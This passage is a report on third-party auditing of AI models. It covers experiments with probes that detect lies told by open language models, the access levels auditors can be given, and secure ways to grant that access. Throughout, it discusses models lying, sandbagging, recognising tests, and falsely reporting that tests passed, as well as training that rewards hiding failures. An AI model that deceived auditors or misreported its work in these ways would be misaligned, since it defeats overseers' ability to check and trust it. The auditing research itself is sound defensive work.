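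A probe may fail simply because its training examples were too narrow. *Telling FIBS* cites recent evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently, and it reports highly effective probes in a setting where earlier researchers had found probes ineffective.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues also asked whether an auditor who cannot get more access could make up for it with more queries or a larger probe. They varied the level of access ℓ, the number of queries n and the size of the probe in parameters p. For each combination, they trained probes and recorded the best score, P(ℓ, n, p).

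A level curve connects all the combinations that give the same score,

P(ℓ, n, p) = c,

much as a contour line on a map connects places at the same height. Suppose one curve passes through a point with deep access and 100 queries and also through a point with shallow access and 3,000 queries. The auditor can then replace the missing access with 2,900 further queries and get an equally good result. If the curve runs parallel to the axis for one resource, adding more of that resource does not change the score. The scores are lower bounds, since a better method might get more out of the same resources.

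Goyal and colleagues number the levels of access from the output inward. At level 0 (ℓ = 0), the auditor sees only the output. Level 1 adds the logit or the word probabilities, and level 2 adds the activations of the hidden layer nearest the output. Higher levels add layers closer to the input. So when they refer to the "first hidden layer" that an auditor can see, they usually mean the last hidden layer in the network.

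#### Fairness

The fairness experiment used 1,650 small classifiers, each of which takes five numbers and returns a yes or a no. With hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, each has only 865 parameters. The probe had to estimate the difference between two groups' average predictions,

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|,

where A marks the group. The researchers scored it by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and the true gap. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it.

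Access to more of the classifier reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Going from 4 to 100 queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

More queries let an auditor estimate the difference between two groups more precisely. If an auditor tests 50 people from each group and about half of each group receives a yes, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10. Four times as many queries would halve it. The auditor can learn relatively little about everyone else from the activations for those 100 people.

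The apparent importance of computing power is less likely to carry over to real audits. The probe's input grew with the number of queries, so the smallest probes had to pass thousands of numbers through layers only one or two units wide. An auditor who subtracts one average from the other needs almost no computing power.

#### Manipulated answers

The next experiment concerned a developer who cheats. For example, an auditor might ask a lender to run its classifier on applicant x, and the lender might instead run it on a different applicant, x̃, and report that result. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and, for each query, chose a substitute that received the opposite prediction with similar confidence and otherwise resembled x as closely as possible.

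They scored detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one:

AUROC = P(s_manipulated > s_honest), with ties counting as half.

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means the probe ranks every manipulated answer above every honest one. The value measures ranking, so an auditor still has to choose a threshold and accept some false alarms.

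With only the yes-or-no prediction, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, the logit added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains details about the applicant that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped.

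In this experiment, neither queries nor computing power could replace access. But the access an auditor needs depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version, the researchers substituted the most similar applicant with the opposite prediction, without matching the confidence. The substitutes then had logits close to zero, and a probe given only the logit detected them almost perfectly. Every version also assumed that the developer hands over genuine activations from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect activations to be harder to fake than a single output, but they did not test a developer who invents them.

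#### Lies by language models

To study lies, Goyal and colleagues used four open models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). They took roughly 5,000 transcripts per model from *Liars' Bench*. In each, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a system prompt (an instruction hidden from the user) tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. The probe received the user's message and the reply, but not the system prompt.

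The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probes, which had about 30,000 parameters per block. Each row includes the information in the rows above it. The percentages show how far through the network a layer is, so 97% is close to the output.

| Access | Mistral, 3,000 transcripts | Gemma, 3,000 | Llama, 3,000 | Qwen, 3,000 | Average, 3,000 | Average, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.798 | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.855 | 0.863 | 0.698 |
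| Word probabilities | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.904 | 0.727 |
| Layer at 97% | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.924 |
| Layer at 95% | 0.968 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.934 |
| Layer at 90% | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.936 |
| Layer at 80% | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.937 |
| Layer at 60% | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.942 |
| Layer at 20% | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.941 |

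Most of the benefit of internals came from one layer near the output. On average, 100 transcripts with that layer gave better results (0.924) than 3,000 without any hidden layer (0.904), but this varied between models. On Gemma, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave 0.932, about the same as the 0.930 from 100 transcripts with the first available hidden layer. On Mistral, the extra transcripts helped more than the layer. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer gave only 0.884, compared with 0.983 for 100 transcripts with one.

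Computing power mattered little. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the average by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, the simple probe with one coefficient per input, did about as well as the neural networks. Collecting the activations, by running all the training and test transcripts through the four models, took only 2.4 hours of computing time on large graphics processors, not counting failed runs.

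The black-box figures probably understate what an auditor could do with the reply text, because the probe received only a compressed count of the tokens in each reply, without their order. In one transcript, Llama says that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, is a kind of Kyrgyz dish. Anyone with an atlas, or a capable language model, could tell from the transcript that this is false. The experiment shows that activations add a great deal to a count of tokens, but not how much they would add to a competent fact-checker's reading of the replies.

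#### Lies of a different kind

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on types of lie that were not in the probes' training data. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes did best when the model falsely described its own character, scoring 0.81 on Llama and 0.79 on Gemma. In that situation, the system prompts can also tell the model to lie, as they did in the probes' training data.

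The probes did much worse when a user announced a harmful purpose and the model chose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Adding the hidden layers to the word probabilities reduced the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.49 on Llama and from 0.56 to 0.47 on Mistral. On Qwen, full access gave 0.74, slightly less than word probabilities alone. The Qwen probe appeared to do well when the model falsely denied knowing an answer, scoring 0.87. But every lie in that set is a denial, while many of the honest replies are not, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising denials. On the denials alone, the score fell to 0.62, though only 47 honest examples remained.

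Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 whenever the probe used hidden layers, although the effect varied between models and types of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to their training lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. Taylor and colleagues trained their deception probes on true and false statements from the same original collection, which makes the blue team's caution easier to understand.

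### Which audit questions gain from internals

Goyal and colleagues conclude that a rule should specify access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. The experiments suggest that an auditor who measures a difference in average outcomes should usually ask for more queries before asking for activations. They also suggest that the case for access to internals is much stronger when an auditor suspects the developer of substituting answers, because a plausible output may contain no sign of the substitution.

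To find hidden capabilities, auditors most need permission to fine-tune the model and enough time to do so on every important task. To detect lies, access to a late layer may be enough if they also have labelled examples of the kind of lie they are looking for. For an open-ended search for unknown faults, the best evidence supports using varied prompts and control over the raw text, with white-box tools as a supplement that may mislead the auditor.

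These recommendations do not all apply equally well to frontier systems, the most capable models of the leading developers. The fairness result should hold best, since the number of queries needed to estimate an average does not depend on the size of the model. The manipulation result is less likely to hold, because a language model's reply, unlike a small classifier's single yes or no, may contain enough detail to reveal that it answers a different question.

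Full access raised the AUROC for detecting lies by 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma when the probes were small and used 3,000 transcripts. Because the benefit differs that much between two open models of similar size, nobody can confidently predict it for a much larger closed model.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a fault that arises during ordinary training may be more diffuse. A frontier model may also recognize when it is being tested, which could make access to its internals more valuable but could equally defeat a probe trained on examples from obvious tests.

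Better evidence about closed models would require the developer's cooperation. Goyal and colleagues' method needs a researcher who knows the right answers and can compare every level of access. A developer could meet both conditions by planting faults in copies of its own model and letting outside teams with different levels of access search for them.

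## Choosing how much access an audit needs

It makes sense to choose the level of access based on the claim being audited, because the experiments with planted faults and known lies did not show that one level suits every audit. Several groups have published numbered scales of access, which are easier to write into an agreement, but an auditor could receive everything at a given level and still lack the one record needed to test the claim.

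### From a claim to an access request

The work has four steps:

1. Write the claim so that evidence could prove it false. Name the version of the model, the conditions and the threshold.
2. Name the evidence that would refute the claim, and say where it would be if it existed.
3. Find the least access that gives the auditor a good chance of seeing that evidence.
4. If the developer grants less, write down what the auditor can no longer conclude.

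A company might claim that its coding assistant "reports its test runs truthfully". A checkable version of that claim might be "In the release of 1 June, in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, the assistant says that tests passed when it has not run them." The evidence against it would be a set of tasks in which the assistant says the tests passed but the log of its actions contains no test run. To check the claim, an auditor would need the replies and logs but not the model's weights.

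Now suppose the company claims that the assistant never *knowingly* misreports a test run. A false report is no longer enough to refute the claim, because the assistant may have lost track of what it did. The auditor also needs some evidence of what information the model had when it replied, and so requests access to activations as well.

### How sure the auditor has to be

The third step depends on how much confidence people need in the answer. Professional auditors distinguish two degrees of assurance, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) summarises for AI developers. The paper covers auditors who work for the company and report to its board, but outside auditors face the same choice. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough suitable evidence to address the risk of stating something inaccurate. Some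 standards also permit limited assurance, a lower degree that reflects what the auditor did, when and how thoroughly. Restricted access to evidence is one recognised reason for giving limited assurance.

Neither degree corresponds to a fixed probability. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that aviation and nuclear power also use the idea of reasonable assurance. It stresses that the degree describes confidence in a conclusion, whether good or bad. For example, an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

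### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. They consider access to the model, information about it, and time separately, then combine them into the levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, checkpoints from training, a version without harmlessness training, chain of thought, switches for the input and output filters | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines, direct access to the filters |
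| Training data | Topics and sources left out, topics with dangerous uses left in, subjects of safety training | Nothing further | Breakdown of the datasets, how the company selected and filtered them |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Connections to tools and data, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal tests | The company's statements about its results | Detailed description of its methods | Full reports and transcripts |
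| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and performance of the filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for larger jumps when the decision to deploy depends on the results. They also match the levels to three standards in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls on signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In their reading, AL1 corresponds to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. Because they worked from public information, they warn that the levels may not match the access companies actually give.

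AL1 gives an auditor more access than the label "black-box" suggests, because it includes querying half-trained checkpoints and switching off the filters, which an ordinary customer cannot do. AL2 gives less than "grey-box" might suggest. Charnock and colleagues include some activations in their general description of grey-box access but none in their list for AL2. An auditor who signs an AL2 agreement and plans to train a lie probe, which needs activations, could find that the agreement does not cover it. Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data belongs to AL2, but fine-tuning with a custom loss function, which changes what the training aims for, belongs to AL3.

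Log-probabilities are a good example of a modest addition that can save a great deal of work. Suppose the auditor wants to know how likely the model is to produce one particular dangerous instruction made up of tokens t₁ to t_k. If the interface returns log-probabilities for text the auditor supplies, the auditor can add them up:

log P(t₁ … t_k | prompt) = Σ_i log p(t_i | prompt, t₁ … t_(i−1)).

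An auditor who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each token can calculate, in one pass through the model, how likely it is to give a particular instruction in reply to a prompt. If that probability is one in a million, an auditor who can only sample replies would need about three million of them for a 95% chance of seeing the instruction at least once. The calculation covers only that exact wording, so the auditor still has to sample replies to estimate how often the model gives the same help in other words.

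Companies can set each axis separately, for instance by giving deep access to the model but little information about its training. Charnock and colleagues think that log-probabilities or better documents can partly make up for a short evaluation. But they say one axis can't always replace another. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find through queries, even with the full training dataset. More access also takes more time to use. If a company hands over 500 pages of internal results three days before release, the auditor can use very little of them, even though the company has met the information requirement.

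### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much they let people believe about a company. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, therefore cover staff, records and computing hardware as well as models.

AAL-1, called limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor queries several versions, reads the chain of thought and logits, switches filters on and off, and interviews key staff. This can reveal dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, or a glaring gap between policy and documents, but not abilities that take skill to draw out. Because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements, it also cannot reveal anything the company hides on purpose. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation through an interface found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. *Frontier AI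 Auditing* concedes that some professions would not call this an audit.

At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the work lasts months and the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and uses some access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging. The auditor also examines samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated computing power, and checks that the model under examination is the one in use. The auditor could then report having reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Auditors at this level can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deliberately deceiving them.

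AAL-3, high assurance, removes the need for most of that trust. Auditors stay for years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine any process or decision. They check the company's computing power against its declared training runs, so a large undisclosed run would leave some computing power unaccounted for. The audit still relies on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

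AAL-4, very high assurance, is for readers who expect the company to use considerable resources to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, keep logs that reveal tampering and take apart samples of hardware. This is comparable to how arms control treaties are verified.

The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4, all "with very high uncertainty". In January 2026 the proposal described AAL-1 as achievable and projected AAL-2 by mid-2026. It projected AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, provided heavy investment began soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

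The two scales are easy to confuse because their numbering is similar. AL3 describes what an auditor receives, possibly for only five weeks, while AAL-3 describes a relationship that lasts years. A team with access to every activation but not to staff or records might satisfy the model-access part of AL3 and still not reach even AAL-2, because it could not check how the company makes decisions. The scales can also place the same item at different levels. Logits are at AAL-1 on the AAL scale, while the AL scale puts log-probabilities at AL2 and full logits at AL3.

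### What each kind of access risks

Neither scale shows how much harm could follow from each grant of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, RUSI's study of the subject, offer an Access–Risk Matrix for that purpose. They developed it in workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists, with support from Google. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker in a meaningful way, and "low" that it contributes little. Part of the matrix looks like this:

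| Access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Getting round its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

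The ratings are based partly on expert judgement about attacks that nobody has reported, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The ratings are most useful for comparing two ways of getting the same evidence. If an auditor wants to know whether certain documents were in the training data, the developer could hand over the data or let the auditor search it. By searching, the auditor can answer the question while learning much less about how to rebuild the model.

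Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, yet fine-tuning, which requires that permission, was the blue team's most effective method against sandbagging. If the auditor works on a separate copy that the company later deletes, tampering cannot affect the model customers use. The altered copy may still give dangerous help while it exists, so its security matters.

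The matrix also uses the labels AL1 to AL3, but changes some of what they cover. Hurel and colleagues put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. Hurel and colleagues also allow selected activations at AL2. Two organisations could therefore agree on "AL2" but expect different kinds of access.

### One model, four claims

Suppose a company plans to sell a more capable version of the coding assistant, and a buyer wants four claims checked. The times below, which assume a team of four, and the computing estimates are rough planning figures. For comparison, Gomez and colleagues set aside 100 person-days of audit work in an example plan for reviewing a company's cyber capability tests. Five people could complete that work in the Code's 20 working days.

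| Claim | Evidence against it | Least access | Time | Compute | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model cannot complete any of 50 specified attacks on test networks | One success, with good tools, varied prompts or fine-tuning | Version without safeguards, chain of thought, the auditor's own tools, fine-tuning | 8 weeks | Large: 50 attacks × 20 attempts × 3 set-ups = 3,000 long runs, plus fine-tuning | Someone may find better tools or prompts later |
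| The model does not knowingly report false test results | False reports where other evidence suggests the model had the right information | Final version, action logs, chain of thought, activations from a late layer | 10 weeks, much of it for labelling examples | Small: several thousand transcripts and a small probe | The probe may miss unfamiliar lies, and the model may recognise the tests |
| Training did not reward the model for hiding failures | Training episodes in which hiding a failure scored higher than admitting it | Scoring code and instructions, a random sample of scored episodes, change logs, use of the original scorer | 6 weeks | Small: scoring a few thousand pairs of replies | Missing logs or undisclosed training runs |
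| The safeguards block harmful requests in everyday use | Harmful requests that the live system answered | Queries to the live system, filter scores, samples of blocked and unblocked traffic, incident records | 6 weeks, then monitoring | Moderate: test attacks and review of sampled traffic | New attacks and later changes to the filters |

The first claim is about what the model can do, so the auditor has to remove anything that would make the model refuse. Looking at activations might help if the auditor suspects sandbagging, but a successful attack refutes the claim without them. If the company won't allow fine-tuning, the auditor can report only that the model failed when prompted, and should say that the model might have held back.

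For the second claim, the auditor can identify the false reports from the action logs. The chain of thought and a probe may indicate whether the model had the correct information. If the company offers AL2 as Charnock and colleagues list it, the auditor can still publish the rate of false reports, but would have to leave out the word "knowingly" or base that word only on the model's written reasoning.

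#### Why the third claim needs records

Activations are of little use for the third claim. A probe might show that the finished model represents a failure it does not mention, but the model could have picked up that habit from the human writing it imitated. To find out what training rewarded, the auditor needs the rewards. Let R be the score an episode received. Among episodes in which the model failed at its task, the auditor can compare

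D = E[R | hid the failure] − E[R | admitted the failure].

If D is above zero, hiding failures went with higher scores. The scorer may not be the cause. For example, the model may have hidden failures more often on easier tasks that earned more partial credit. To check, the auditor can take one episode, write two final reports that differ only in whether they admit the failure, and run both through the original scorer. If the dishonest report consistently scores higher, the scorer rewards concealment.

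A random sample can miss rare episodes. Suppose the company trained on two million episodes and the auditor draws 3,000 at random without finding any that rewarded concealment. The auditor can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.1%, which still allows for up to about 2,000 such episodes. The auditor has to draw the sample, since a company that chooses the episodes could leave out the bad ones.

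A numbered level may not supply these records. For AL3, Charnock and colleagues list datasets, filtering and safety data in detail but not the scoring code or scored episodes, so an auditor could receive every activation and every item on the list and still be unable to test the claim. AAL-2 includes samples of training logs, which are closer to what the auditor needs. Gomez and colleagues add the history of changes to training code and configuration files, which an auditor can search for undocumented changes. In this example, that history might show that engineers replaced the scorer halfway through training, and the auditor would then need both versions.

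#### Why the fourth claim needs logs

The fourth claim concerns a working service, so the auditor has to see what happened on that service. Records of blocked requests show only what the filters caught. To find harmful requests the filters missed, the auditor must also look at requests that went through. Random sampling is slow. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and gets an answer, the auditor would need to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. With the filters' scores, the auditor can concentrate on requests that only just passed, and take a smaller random sample of the rest in case the filters scored some harmful requests as clearly safe.

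### Which version of the model to examine

A developer usually has several models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a portfolio of checkpoints, research models, partner previews, customer-specific versions and internal tools. An access agreement should therefore specify which version each claim covers.

To check claims about how the product behaves, the auditor should examine the final model with the same system prompt, tools and filters that customers will get. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cryptographic comparison to confirm that the tested weights match those in production. A hash function turns the file of weights into a short string, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the string. The auditor computes the string for the tested model and compares it with the production model's string. A match doesn't verify the system prompt or filters. A mismatch may be harmless if the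 company compresses the weights before deployment, but the auditor then needs a record of the compression or a statistical comparison of the two models' outputs.

With earlier checkpoints, an auditor can find out when a behaviour appeared. If the assistant cannot be caught hiding failures at one checkpoint but can at the next, the auditor knows to read the training records from that interval first. Evaluation awareness rose during an OpenAI training run, and nobody could have measured that rise from the final model alone. An auditor can also start testing a checkpoint before training ends, although the results may not hold after further training.

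Testing a version without safeguards gives auditors a better idea of the worst a model could do if its protections failed. The company may switch off the filters around the model or supply a "helpful-only" version that never had harmlessness training, and the agreement should specify which. A helpful-only version has different weights from the product, so if it lies to the auditor, that is a reason to investigate the product but not proof that the product lies.

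The version that the company's own staff use may carry the most risk. It can have broader permissions and fewer filters than the public product, and some models are only used internally. A clean report on the public assistant would not cover an internal copy that can change the company's training code. To assess a claim about the company's use of AI in general, the auditor first needs a list of the internal versions and their permissions.

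### How audits with access still fail

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week each with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. In the sandbagging game, the blue team cleared a model that was sandbagging after running out of time.

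During a longer audit of 20 working days, the company may keep changing the model and release a version the auditor never saw. The auditor could do most of the work on a late checkpoint and save a few days to repeat the most informative tests on the final version. If the results differ, the company has to delay the release or the auditor has to state in the report that the main findings concern an older model.

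Testing the wrong version can produce an accurate but misleading result. If the auditor tried the 50 attacks on the public assistant and it refused them all, the report would show that its safeguards work against those requests. A reader might mistake the result for evidence that the model lacks the ability, and it would not help anyone plan for the theft of the weights. Settings cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If a company gives the assistant a new tool a week after the audit, the assistant's abilities change even though its weights do not.

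Sometimes an auditor cannot answer the question with the access they have, however long they are given. OpenAI told METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That statement is useful, but an outsider cannot use it to judge whether the internal tests were any good. In an invented example from Gomez and colleagues, an auditor asks for the conversations behind past incidents and learns that the company deleted them under its normal retention rules. More access would not recover them, so the auditor should report that the claim remains untested, and can recommend that the company keep such records in future.

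A company may have a sound reason to refuse access, such as privacy law or export controls, and the auditor can then narrow the conclusion to what the remaining evidence supports. If the company refuses without adequate justification, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company's claim.

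## Providing access without releasing the model

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a language model still under development, to outside researchers it had approved. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues list this as an example of accidental exposure. But auditors can do most of their work without a copy of the model. To train a lie probe or fine-tune a model, an auditor needs to run calculations on the weights and see the results, which is possible without moving the weights.

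### How much data has to move

Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The weights fill 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on a small portable drive. Activations take up more room than people expect. If the model has 100 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token, one token produces

16,384 × 2 × 100 ≈ 3.3 million bytes, or 3.3 MB.

A modest audit might run a million tokens through the model, roughly 750,000 words. The auditor could then export any of the following:

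| Export | Size | Time at 60 MB a second |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 layers | 3.3 TB | 15 hours |
| One layer | 33 GB | 9 minutes |
| One four-byte score per token | 4 MB | Under a tenth of a second |
| For comparison, the weights | 1 TB | 4.6 hours |

A network can carry 3.3 TB, but regular exports of that size make theft of the weights hard to notice, because the weights are less than a third as large. If the company limits exports to 1 GB a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to remove the weights, while the auditor could still export 250 sets of scores a day. A linear probe for one layer has only 16,385 numbers, so sending it to the model is much easier than exporting the activations.

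Activations can also give the weights away. Inside a layer, the model multiplies a vector x by a table of weights W to get y = Wx. If an auditor records x and y for enough different tokens and arranges them as the columns of two tables, X and Y, then

W = Y X⁻¹.

If the input vector x has 16,384 entries, about 16,384 tokens would in principle be enough to recover the weight matrix, although rounding makes the result less exact. Returning the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication is therefore close to handing over the model. Returning only one vector per layer reveals less, because nonlinear steps separate each vector from the next. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with access to activations and gradients may be able to recover internal parameters or even weights, and that log-probabilities alone can reveal the width of a model's layers.

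For both reasons, the analysis should run beside the model and export only summaries. The summaries also need limits, because dishonest code could disguise weights as scores. If each run exports 4 MB, copying out the weights this way would take 250,000 runs, so capping the number of runs helps protect them even if nobody notices the dishonest code.

### Five ways to arrange it

The arrangements differ most in who has to trust whom.

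| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What the developer learns of the tests | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff run the auditor's code | The results they return | Code, prompts and results | The test questions |
| Interface to the internals | The values the interface allows out | Prompts and operations | Architecture, or weights if it returns too much |
| Work on company premises | Models, records and staff, within agreed limits | Usually everything the auditor does on company machines | Whatever the auditor remembers or carries out |
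| Secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer | Results of a computation both sides approved | The code, but not the test questions or replies | Architecture, and secrets that escape through hardware flaws |
| Cryptographic proof | The result of one stated test, and the architecture | The whole test | Whatever the result implies |

#### The developer's staff run the code

The auditor writes the code for an analysis, tries it on an open model and sends it to the company. An engineer there checks the code, adapts it to the company's systems, runs it and returns the results. This is close to Shevlane's early suggestion that researchers submit code without receiving the model's parameters.

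The technology already exists inside companies. Since at least 2021, Anthropic has had an internal system called Garçon that lets its researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Anthropic staff also suppressed evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, which shows that developers can run such experiments at frontier scale. The main direct requirement is engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues note that engineers with the right experience may have no time to spare, and suggest a dedicated liaison to coordinate the work.

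This arrangement makes the audit slower and less independent. Auditors usually decide what to try next from the last result, so if each request takes a day, a 20-day audit allows at most 20 rounds of questions. The developer also sees all the test questions and could train its next model on them. The arrangement alone doesn't prove that the engineer ran the code at all, or ran it on the right model.

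#### An interface to the internals

An interface lets the auditor run experiments without waiting for an engineer. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system for open models. NNsight is a software library on the researcher's own computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service supported by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large models loaded and ready.

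One of their examples uses the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher writes a few lines of code that set three chosen neurons in one layer to 10 and save the output. An experiment like this then goes through four steps:

1. NNsight records the code as a graph of operations without running it. Connections called getters read values from the model's computation, and setters put changed values back.
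2. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. The graph may not contain loops, so a change late in the model cannot affect a value the experiment has to read earlier.
3. NDIF runs the model and inserts the operations at the right points.
4. The service returns only the values the researcher marked to save.

In the example, the change makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". The same method works for probes, gradients and training loops.

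Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also tested whether speed depends on where the analysis runs. An older system, Petals, sends activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. Petals and NDIF took about the same time for ordinary queries, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations, because it calculated the final measure on the server and sent back only that.

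NDIF also saves money by letting many researchers share one loaded copy of a model. Garçon's users can run any code, so each needs a separate copy for safety. A graph of known operations is easier to check than arbitrary code, and a developer could automatically refuse any request that saves a table of weights or a whole layer's activations. The developer can also read the graph and prompts, so the auditor's tests are no more secret than before.

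The largest model in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' pilot was the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. NDIF does not provide access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Its creators believe companies could adopt the design without revealing their models' parameters. This is plausible given how NDIF works, but their experiments did not test the design against an auditor trying to steal the model.

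#### Working on company premises

Auditors can also work on site. The company screens them, gives them temporary accounts that close automatically, and puts them in a room with company machines. Charnock and colleagues list further safeguards that other industries use routinely, including escorts, document review rooms and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. The auditors run tests and read records there, and take out only notes or results that the company has checked.

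Auditors who work on the company's own machines can investigate more broadly than an interface would allow. If an odd result leads to a question about the training code, the auditor can open the code and ask the engineer who wrote it. An interface allows this only if someone planned for the question. The disadvantage is that the company can record everything the auditor types, including secret test questions.

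Guards can search on-site evaluators' bags for drives, but they can't stop evaluators from remembering what they learn. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. On-site work also requires more travel, supervision and staff time than the other arrangements.

Frontier developers have let outsiders work in their offices, but being on site does not guarantee access to a model's internals. Researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's offices could not even query the main model.

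#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory and keeps everyone out, including the machine's owner. The hardware also computes a hash of the software inside the enclave and signs it with a key built into the chip. The signed hash is called an attestation. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can compare it with the hash of the approved code to check that the enclave is running that code.

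OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each side prepared its confidential material and a mock version with the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions and submitted the code, with rules for what could go in and come out.
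3. Both sides read and signed the code. They could also check the enclave's attestation.
4. The model and test questions travelled into the enclave over encrypted links. It ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds on a joint call. The transfers and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. But Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, instead of one of its own models, and the test used just five rows of data. The pilot shows that two organisations can follow the procedure, but it provides very little evidence about how it would work on a large model.

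OpenMined's later report, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, describes tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and Singapore's AI safety institute. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. This is the best evidence that a company will put a closed commercial model into an enclave for outsiders to test. However, Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the account comes from OpenMined, which develops the software. It mentions only prompts and responses, so an auditor would learn about as much from a private black-box test.

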